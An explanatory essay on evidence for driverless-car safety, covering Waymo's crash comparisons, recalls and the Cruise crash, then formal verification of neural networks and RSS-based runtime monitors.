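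Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their city-wide average is 3.2. If robotaxis do 80% of their driving in the centre, the fair comparison is with a human rate of 6.8, and using the city average would make them look more than twice as bad as they are. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison may be unfair to a fleet that drives a lot at night.

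The comparison leaves out some harm. If a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane and two other cars collide while avoiding it, Waymo doesn't count the crash, because neither car touched the robotaxi. Police data also leave out human drivers in the same position, so the comparison is consistent, but it would hide a problem if robotaxis stopped in awkward places more often than people do.

This benchmark is also a modest standard in one respect. As Teoh and colleagues point out, the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating them doesn't make a car "safe". Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

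### Checking Waymo's figures

Waymo's method has been peer reviewed, most recently in Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which Waymo lists as its own research. The paper covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and sorts crashes into 11 types. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than for human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%), and no type of crash was significantly more common. Reviewers can check whether the method is sound and the conclusions follow, but they don't recount the crashes.

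For the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues took federal reports on all companies' driverless and test cars from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and excluded incidents that were not really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. They read the remaining 736 reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

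Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its cars almost never ran into the vehicle in front. Other drivers did run into Waymo's cars from behind, but somewhat less often than into each other.

| Analysis | Who did it | Driverless miles | Human drivers it compares with | Result |
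|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's published record | Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Drivers in the same counties, weighted towards the areas Waymo uses | 82% fewer injury crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues | Published as Waymo research, with peer review | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Drivers in the same locations, on the same types of road | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections |
| Teoh and colleagues | IIHS, as a preprint | 50 million, to December 2024 | Drivers across each urban area, without weighting | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to police, 81% fewer injury crashes |

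The choice of benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would lower its figure to about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and the surrounding area, while Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, and the IIHS figures give about 76% fewer. For all crashes worth reporting to police, the IIHS reduction in the city is only 35%.

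In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% higher than that of human drivers, but they based this on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

Critics want more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners, according to a Quartz summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The IIHS study only partly meets this criticism. The institute paid for the work and its researchers made their own judgements, but the companies wrote the crash reports and Waymo supplied its own mileage. The two studies also cover nearly the same miles, so they analyse largely the same crashes. About four fifths of Waymo's current mileage came after both studies.

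Insurance claims provide another check. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer liability claims for bodily injury than human drivers over 25 million miles. Claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police, but Waymo took part in this study too.

Some of the reduction in injuries is explained by robotaxis often driving empty, which leaves fewer people in them to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. But Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and its own airbags work whether or not anyone is in the car.

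None of these objections comes close to overturning the result. Different researchers, using different definitions of a crash and comparing against different groups of human drivers, all found that Waymo's cars crash much less often. The exact percentage is less certain than the figure of 94.82% makes it look.

### School buses

A car can break an important safety rule many times without hitting anyone. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove past them while children could still be crossing.

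Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall filing with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

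It is reasonable for the car to wait for a school bus and to avoid blocking buses. The feature was already there, but this behavior appeared only after engineers changed a different part of the software. The rule about waiting for school buses is in the traffic code, so people already knew how to write it. A test in which a simulated bus kept its stop arm out long enough might have caught the problem before release.

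Waymo found the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about a bus in Atlanta. By then Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, and NHTSA (2025) thought similar incidents had probably happened before. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

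Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally. The Austin school district reported 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school. Five of the violations happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to say that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. By mid-January the district had counted 24, according to Ekbatani's (2026) *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

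One of the later cases had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin before any other vehicle did. It sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the car: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this as a preliminary account. Changing how the software ranks its two rules would not have corrected the assistant's answer.

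Five human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo's cars may not be worse than people at this. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the company didn't include those rates in its filing. NHTSA has since opened a second investigation into whether the fix worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

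Two more recalls followed in 2026. In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 units of its driving system because cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to NHTSA (2026). In June, it recalled 3,871 because cars might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, so its good record there was little evidence that its cars were safe on freeways.

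### Emergency scenes

In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to every developer of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulances. His letter listed cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency". ISO 21448 uses the same term for hazards that arise without a malfunction. He wrote that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", and asked the developers to explain their solutions by the end of the month.

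Crash statistics can miss the harm a driverless car causes by delaying emergency services. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for three minutes and a patient two streets away dies of a heart attack, the statistics won't include that death. An opinion piece in Streetsblog makes the same criticism of the IIHS result and argues that federal standards should test what a car does in unusual situations, including how people with authority can override it.

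The letter is good evidence that the problem exists but poor evidence of how common it is, because it gives no number of incidents and no comparison with human drivers, who also block ambulances. It names no company, although The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* took the details to point to Waymo, which has the largest US fleet.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues in Smart Cities Dive for judging driverless cars by consistent data over millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". He is right about crash rates, since one crash is weak evidence about a fleet that drives two million miles a week. A single incident can still be enough to show how a system fails. One robotaxi driving past a school bus is a reason to look at the software, because every car in the fleet runs the same release.

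### The Cruise crash

Cruise, owned by General Motors, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged them, probably causing further injuries. Cruise stopped its driverless operations that month. In 2024, it agreed to a consent order with NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully.

Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and Uber's in Tempe were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. The Cruise car did not cause the original collision, and a requirement to avoid pedestrians would not have specified what the car should do once a pedestrian was underneath it. A crash count would also include just one injury crash whether the car stayed still afterwards or dragged someone along the road.

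All the statistics above depend on companies reporting their crashes honestly, and the regulator found that one of the leading companies had not done so. Nothing suggests that Waymo has hidden any crashes, and anyone can download its data and match it to the federal reports. But Waymo also files those reports, so trusting the crash record still means trusting some of the company's internal procedures.

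### Waymo's process or its product

Waymo's record is product evidence. It supports high confidence that the cars Waymo has operated so far, on surface streets in five areas with little snow, have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

This confidence came after deployment. If human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a fleet must drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it has a lower rate. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had driven only about 10 million miles without a driver by the end of 2023. For the first three years, passengers and pedestrians had to rely on Waymo's development process and tests, because its road record was too short to be much evidence about serious injuries.

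Waymo argues that the results now justify that reliance. It approves each software release through its Safety Framework, and it says good results on the road build confidence that the same process will work in new areas. This argument has some merit. The process has approved many releases and several new cities, and injury crashes are well below the human benchmark in all five cities. Most software companies have much weaker support for their processes, since they usually have no measured failure rate to check them against.

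However, the process also approved the release whose cars drove past school buses, and the overall crash rate would hardly reveal a bad release. Suppose one release were as dangerous as human drivers and stayed in service for six weeks, at two million miles a week. It would add two or three serious crashes to Waymo's total, and the company could still report about 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over its whole record.

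Nobody outside Waymo can tell which parts of its work produced the low crash rate. The cause might be the release tests, the sensors, the remote assistants, the choice of streets, or how quickly engineers fix problems found in service. To separate these effects, researchers would need several operators with different methods and known crash rates, and so far they have one. Waymo's record is decent evidence that the organisation as a whole can run this service safely, but much weaker evidence that another company would get the same result by copying its documented procedures.

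### Tesla and other operators

Waymo's results show that a car can drive more safely than the average person even though nobody has written a complete specification for its learned parts. That should make people less sceptical of driverless cars in general, but it doesn't show whether a particular company's cars are that safe.

Teoh and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo's own future locations. Waymo's record can't show that a Tesla is safe, for example, because Tesla drives with a single end-to-end network, which it trains and tests in its own way. Remote assistance also differs between companies, and an investigation by Senator Edward Markey (2026) found that their policies and the qualifications they ask for "vary widely".

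Other companies don't publish comparable mileage, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes serious enough to report to police for Cruise's driverless cars and 64 for Waymo's. If Cruise had driven only 10 million miles, though, its crash rate would have been more than three times Waymo's.

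Regulators could fix this fairly easily. Teoh and colleagues recommend that operators report their mileage by month and location, and state whether a human was supervising the car. Every operator already has this information, and US rules already require operators to report their crashes.

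## What formal verification proves about code and neural networks

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. It requires a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be proved. Unlike road tests, a proof can cover situations that no car has met yet, so it might save a company some of those hundreds of millions of test miles.

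Suppose the system is an emergency brake that comes on fully when a car travelling at *v* metres per second is *v*²/12 + 1 metres from an obstacle. In the model of the environment, the obstacle stands still, the car detects it in time, and the road is dry enough for the car to lose 6 metres per second of speed every second. The property to prove is that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. A car that slows at this rate stops within *v*²/12 metres, so it stops at least a metre short of the obstacle. This proof covers every speed, including speeds nobody has tested.

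On a wet road, the same car might slow by only 4 metres per second each second. At 20 metres per second, the brake comes on 34 metres from the obstacle, but the car now needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second. The proof is correct for every case in the model, but the model did not include wet roads.

### Proofs about ordinary code

Ordinary code suits formal verification because the code is a precise description of what the program does. Some useful properties also apply to almost every program. For example, no program should try to store a number too large for the space set aside for it.

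Suppose a programmer stores the distance to an obstacle in millimetres, as a signed 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. An obstacle 40 metres ahead is 40,000 millimetres away. On many computers the stored number wraps round to −25,536, which puts the obstacle about 25.5 metres behind the car. This error is called an overflow.

An analysis tool can find the error without running the program. If the sensor reports distances up to 200 metres, the tool works out that the stored number could reach 200,000 and warns the programmer. If she switches to centimetres, the number can't exceed 20,000, and the tool proves that no distance the sensor reports will cause an overflow. If the company later fits a sensor with a range of 400 metres, the proof no longer applies.

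Tools can rule out some memory errors in a similar way, by showing that a program never reads beyond the end of a list. They can also show that a program meets its deadlines. The emergency brake in the V-model example had to command braking within 200 milliseconds. If the program handles at most 200 objects, spends at most 0.5 milliseconds on each, and needs at most 60 milliseconds for everything else, it always finishes within 160 milliseconds. That proof relies on a model of the car's computer, including any other programs that might slow the braking program down.

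These errors also matter in software that runs neural networks. In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, part of the University of York's safety guidance, Khlaaf and Ryan describe running an analysis tool on the C and C++ code of YOLO, a well-known object detector. The tool flagged memory leaks and unchecked memory operations that could load wrong but plausible numbers into the network. It also found that two parts of a demonstration program might use the same camera image at once, which could corrupt the image. If a car used that code, the corrupted image could make the detector miss an object.

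The tool in this experiment searches for likely bugs, so a clean result would be weaker than a proof that there are none. Khlaaf and Ryan also warn that almost no such tools exist for Python, which many machine-learning developers use.

A car could pass all these checks and still hit someone. Uber's rule in Tempe, which discarded an object's past positions whenever its class changed, could have run on time without any overflow or memory error. Checking the code shows even less about how a neural network will behave, because most of the code just multiplies and adds numbers that came from training. A proof that it does this arithmetic safely would hold equally for a network that recognises every pedestrian and one that recognises none.

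### Local robustness and interval bounds

To prove something about the network's answers, researchers need a property they can write down. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so researchers often choose a property that doesn't require that definition: a small change to the input should not change the answer.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls a network δ-locally robust at an input *x* if it gives the same answer for every input *x′* whose values each differ from those in *x* by at most δ. For an image, this means every pixel can become lighter or darker by up to δ, in any combination, without changing the answer.

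A very small network shows how a tool can prove this. Its only input, *x*, measures how strongly a figure stands out from the road behind it. The network has two neurons, and each does a simple calculation and replaces any negative result with zero:

- The first neuron outputs *x*, or zero if *x* is negative.
- The second neuron outputs *x* − 1, or zero if that is negative.
- The score is the first output minus the second, minus 0.5. The network reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero.

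When *x* is 3, the neurons output 3 and 2, so the score is 0.5 and the network reports a pedestrian. To check what happens near 3, a tool can calculate the lowest and highest value that each neuron could output, and combine these into bounds on the score. This method is called interval bound propagation:

| δ | Range of *x* | First neuron | Second neuron | Bounds on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
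| 0.2 | 2.8 to 3.2 | 2.8 to 3.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 to 3.4 | 2.6 to 3.4 | 1.6 to 2.4 | −0.3 to 1.3 |
| 2.6 | 0.4 to 5.6 | 0.4 to 5.6 | 0 to 4.6 | −4.7 to 5.1 |

For δ = 0.2, the score can't fall below 0.1, so the tool has proved the network robust for every *x* between 2.8 and 3.2. There are infinitely many such values, and the tool covered them all with a few subtractions.

For δ = 0.4, the bounds include negative scores, so the tool's result is inconclusive, even though the network is robust here too. The lower bound of −0.3 combines the first neuron's output at *x* = 2.6 with the second neuron's output at *x* = 3.4, but *x* can't have both values at once. Whenever *x* is above 1, the second output is 1 less than the first, so the score is 0.5.

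For δ = 2.6, the bounds are again inconclusive, but this time the network is not robust. At *x* = 0.4 the neurons output 0.4 and 0, so the score is −0.1 and the network no longer reports a pedestrian. This input is a counterexample, meaning that the property fails for it, and engineers can run it through the network to confirm the failure.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", as the interval method did for δ = 0.4. A complete verifier will either prove the property or find a counterexample if it has enough time and memory.

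The tool can decide more cases by splitting the range and checking each part. If it divides 2.6 to 3.4 at the midpoint, the lower bound on the score is 0.1 in each half, which proves that the network is robust for δ = 0.4.

Complete verifiers can also split the problem into cases by what each neuron does. Each neuron in the example either passes on a positive number or outputs zero, and once a tool fixes which one happens at every neuron, the rest is simple arithmetic. Two neurons give at most four combinations, but 300 could give 2^300, too many for any computer to check. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is an NP-complete problem, a kind for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In practice, good tools avoid most of the splitting because they can often show that a neuron's state is already settled or doesn't matter.

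### Aircraft collision avoidance

An early success in verifying neural networks involved ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which developers worried was too large for certified aircraft computers. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than three megabytes.

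Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An earlier certification method used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient to rule out faulty advice between the tested points.

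These networks suited proof because each of their five inputs is a physical quantity with a known range, and engineers could specify the correct advice. One property required a network to advise a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Another prohibited the advice "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Katz and colleagues proved the first property for the single network it concerned and the second for all 42 networks they tested. A driving system, by contrast, cannot determine from five numbers whether there is a child behind a parked van.

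The properties could still be wrong. One required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The tool found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. For another property, a counterexample revealed a real disagreement with the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining. Someone who understood the system had to validate the properties by deciding which failures mattered.

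Katz and colleagues also did not prove that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision. That proof would have required a model of how both aircraft move, which they left for later work.

In 2017, proving one property took about four and a half days of computing across 41 networks, and the tool timed out on the other four. By 2026, three tools could decide all 186 combinations of network and property in a standard ACAS Xu test set, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination.

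### What the tools could handle in 2026

That result comes from an annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from the 16 reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

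The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic incomplete verifier, proved only 544 properties. Splitting therefore seems to help a great deal, although SuperSimple also ran on a computer without a graphics processor.

The 94% makes the tools look more widely useful than they are. Almost a third of the problems involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and participants vote on which problem sets to include. The winner's results on individual sets vary much more:

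| Problem set | Parameters per network | Input values | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet-16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

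How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its number of parameters. The winner proved all 18 properties of the largest network in the table, but some of those properties allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet 77 of their 200 problems remained undecided.

The traffic-sign problems are the closest to driving, and they had the worst results. They allowed each pixel value to change by between 1 and 15, and no tool proved any network robust for any image. At least six of the counterexamples were for a network that correctly recognises 96% of German signs in ordinary tests.

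Tools did better on a version of the object detector YOLO. In 66 of 72 cases, the winning tool proved that the network would still find the same object after small changes to the image. But the organisers of this problem set had replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one, which takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has more than 200 times as many input values, and a driverless car may combine images from several cameras, taken at many moments. One smaller problem set used an input of 1.2 million values, but all six of its problems had counterexamples, so it gives no evidence that the tools can prove anything at that size.

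Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but so far these networks have been rather inaccurate. One such network correctly classified 57% of ordinary test images. A tool could prove for only 35% of the test images that the network would still classify them correctly after any change of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

The tools can also be wrong. If one tool claims a proof and no other tool finds a valid counterexample, the competition counts the proof as correct. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool managed more than 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but the organisers had already removed most images with easily found counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose faulty verifiers. Even the winning tool received a penalty for an incorrect result on a set designed to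 catch such faults.

Rounding can also cause errors. Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but a car's computer rounds them, which can change the answer when a score is very close to the threshold. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Fog and parked vans

Even a perfect verifier would prove robustness only to the changes someone specified. Most of the image problems above allow each pixel to change only slightly, but fog can change pixels much more.

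Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 60 out of 255 and the road behind it has a brightness of 140. Fog raises these to 120 and 150. The coat has changed by 60 levels, so a proof for changes of up to 8 levels doesn't cover the foggy image.

No limit on pixel changes works here, because any limit large enough to include fog also includes pictures with nobody visible in them. A proof of robustness to changes of up to 60 levels, for example, would also have to cover a picture in which the coat has brightened to 100 and the road has darkened to 100, so the pedestrian is invisible. A network that still reported a pedestrian would be guessing. A parked van that hides half of the pedestrian causes the same difficulty, because it replaces some pixels entirely and leaves others unchanged.

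A proof about 10,000 test images also covers only the small neighbourhoods around those images, and the next image from the car's camera will almost certainly be outside all of them. Khlaaf and Ryan doubt that such proofs support any clear claim about safety. A network that never reports a pedestrian is unsafe, but it is perfectly robust because small changes to an image never change its output.

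The proofs are still useful when someone might tamper with the camera's signal, because they can set a limit on what small changes could achieve. The counterexamples are useful too, since developers can reproduce and study the 36 failures in their traffic-sign networks. But neither the proofs nor the counterexamples show that a car will notice a pedestrian in fog.

### Proofs over generated images

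One response is to replace arbitrary pixel changes with meaningful ones. A second neural network, called a generator, can turn a few numbers into a picture. Researchers then use a tool to try to prove that a property holds for every picture the generator makes from a given range of numbers.

The 2026 competition included a generator that draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property to be proved is that this estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. Unlike local robustness, this property is about something in the world. The best tools proved the property in 8 of 21 cases, found counterexamples in 12, and left one undecided.

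The generator is the model of the environment, so the proof covers only the pictures it can produce. If it was trained on pictures of cars in daylight, there may be no choice of the five numbers that produces a lorry at night. The pictures are also tiny, at most 64 by 64 pixels. A larger and more varied generator would model the road better, but it would probably make the proof harder, and someone would still have to show that its pictures are realistic enough.

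In another set of problems from the competition, a network identifies objects in a room while the camera moves or turns slightly. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties and found counterexamples to 6. But the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels that far in less than a millionth of a second.

### Passing perception errors to a verified controller

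Engineers can also accept that the network will make mistakes, measure how often it does, and prove something about the rest of the system given that error rate. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) call their version of this method DeepDECS in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*.

The running example is a robot that crosses a warehouse or similar space. At each waypoint, a neural network predicts whether the robot is about to collide with another moving machine, and an ordinary program, the controller, decides whether the robot should go or wait. The probability that the robot completes its journey without a collision must be at least 0.9.

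DeepDECS first runs the network on test data and applies checks to each prediction, such as whether the network's confidence is at least 80% after a correction for overconfidence, and whether the network is locally robust at that input. For each combination of passed and failed checks, engineers measure how often the network was right. They put these rates into a Markov model, which lists the situations the robot can be in and the probability of moving from each one to the next. A program then searches for controllers that meet the requirement in this model and strike a good compromise between safety and speed.

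A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the checks help. Suppose the robot passes ten waypoints, and at each one it has a 5% chance of being on a collision course. The network misses a quarter of these collision courses. If the robot always acts on the network's output, its chance of colliding at each waypoint is 5% × 25%, or 1.25%, and it completes only 88% of its journeys without a collision, which is below the required 90%.

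Now suppose that 70% of predictions pass the checks, and that the network misses 10% of collision courses among them and 60% among the rest. If the robot waits for the other machine to pass whenever a prediction fails the checks, the chance of a collision at each waypoint falls to 5% × 70% × 10%, or 0.35%. With the same neural network, the robot then completes about 97% of its journeys safely, but it has to wait at about three waypoints per journey.

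DeepDECS also partly addresses the problem that a proof about test images doesn't cover the next image, because the controller can run the checks on each new input during operation if they are fast enough. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving* describes a prototype that uses DeepDECS for cars that sometimes hand control back to a human. A network predicts how quickly the driver would respond, and a controller alerts drivers who seem too distracted. Calinescu and colleagues evaluated both the robot and the driver system in simulation, so the results are evidence that the method can work, but not that it makes real cars safer.

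The proof is only as reliable as the measured error rates. If the warehouse buys a kind of forklift that is new to the network, the network may fail to detect it at every waypoint, possibly with confident and locally robust outputs each time. The 97% would then be wrong even though the calculation was correct. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates separate error rates for different environmental conditions, which would help if the engineers already knew that a condition mattered. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) produces a new controller during operation when the network's measured uncertainty changes, but a person or system has to detect that change first.

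Driving also requires much lower error rates than the robot example, in which Calinescu and colleagues assume that collisions are not catastrophic. Suppose a proof about a driverless car assumes that its perception misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million. To support that assumption with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3 million representative encounters without a miss, by the same zero-failure bound that applies to road miles. That is easier than driving hundreds of millions of miles without a death, because engineers can collect the encounters separately and use the proof to work out what the miss rate implies for the car's safety, though they still have to know which encounters are representative.

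## Proving driving rules and supervising the learned part

An engineer who can't prove that a network recognises pedestrians may still be able to prove that the car will brake in time for anything the network detects. Engineers can leave the learned driver unproved, write a partial specification that covers only safe motion, and have a small, separate component enforce it. The learned driver controls the car as long as it meets the specification.

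The enforcing component has to be small because proving software correct takes a lot of work. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took about 200,000 hand-written lines and 25 to 30 person-years.

### A safe following distance

The best-known partial specification for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Three researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed it: Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its simplest rule covers one car following another in a single lane. The car behind must leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes hard, even if the car behind reacts late and is speeding up at the time. The smallest safe gap is:

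*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The symbols are:

- *v* is the speed of the car behind, and *u* is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the response time of the car behind.
- *a* is the most the car behind might accelerate during that time.
- *b* is the least it will brake afterwards.
- *B* is the hardest the car in front might brake.

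Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour). The car behind responds within 0.5 seconds, accelerates at no more than 3 m/s² until it responds, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The car behind covers this at its original speed before it responds | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 m |
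| It covers this much more by speeding up | ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 0.4 m |
| It then brakes to a stop from 21.5 m/s | 21.5² / (2 × 4) | 57.8 m |
| The car in front also moves forward as it stops | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 m |
| Smallest safe gap | | 43.2 m |

The proof that this is enough is short. The car in front brakes harder, so once the car behind is faster, it stays faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula leaves just enough room for them to stop without touching. The cars also can't collide until the gap has shrunk to the safe distance, so if the car behind responds every time that happens, it never hits the car in front.

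The result depends on the values engineers choose. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the safe gap rises to 48.2 metres. If it hits a stationary lorry, it may stop almost at once, and the car behind then needs about 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than *B*. But a car that allowed for every possibility would have to treat all the traffic ahead as stationary, and it would hold up everyone behind it. The researchers want regulators to settle on reasonable values.

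With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to guarantee that a car never causes a crash. They don't promise that it will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by others, can't stop one of them from swerving into it. Besides keeping its distance, the car must not cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and it must take care where it can't see far. It must also avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another.

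Other researchers have since examined the mathematics of RSS. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses it as a case study in formal verification. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logic, describes the goal of RSS as a set of rules mathematically proven to prevent collisions, and discusses what RSS still needs to reach that goal.

### When the reported gap is wrong

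Suppose the true gap is 40 metres but the car's perception system measures it as 50. A component that enforces the rule compares 50 with the required 43.2 and classifies the gap as safe, although it is more than 3 metres too short.

The proof still holds. It shows that a car with a gap of at least 43.2 metres can avoid a collision, and this car's gap is smaller. The mistake is in one of the three inputs to any proof, the model of the environment, which was built on the assumption that perception measures distances correctly.

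If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the error stays at 10 metres, the car behind may respond too late. In the worst case the rule allows, its braking would stop it just behind where it perceives the other car's bumper. That point is 10 metres beyond the real bumper, so the car behind would hit the car in front at about 9 metres per second (20 miles per hour).

If engineers knew that the error never exceeded 10 metres, they could require a reported gap of 53.2 metres. But they would need evidence for the 10-metre limit, and no margin helps if the perception system fails to detect the car in front.

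### A complex driver and a simple checker

A runtime monitor that enforces the following distance repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned driver proposes a path and speed.
2. The monitor takes the two cars' speeds and calculates the safe gap.
3. If the reported gap is larger, the monitor lets the proposal through to the steering, throttle and brakes.
4. If the gap is too small, the monitor blocks the proposal and a simple controller brakes.
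5. Once the gap is safe again by a clear margin, the learned driver gets control back.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes this way of using RSS. The margin in the last step prevents control from switching back and forth when the gap is near 43 metres.

Koopman and Wagner recommended a similar division of work in their 2016 paper on testing autonomous vehicles. A complex component drives, and a simpler one checks whether its output is acceptable and shuts the driving component down if not. Developers can then apply the strictest process to the checker and a less demanding one to the driving component, because a fault in the driving component is dangerous only if the checker misses it. A car can't switch itself off on a motorway, so it also needs something that can bring it to a safe stop.

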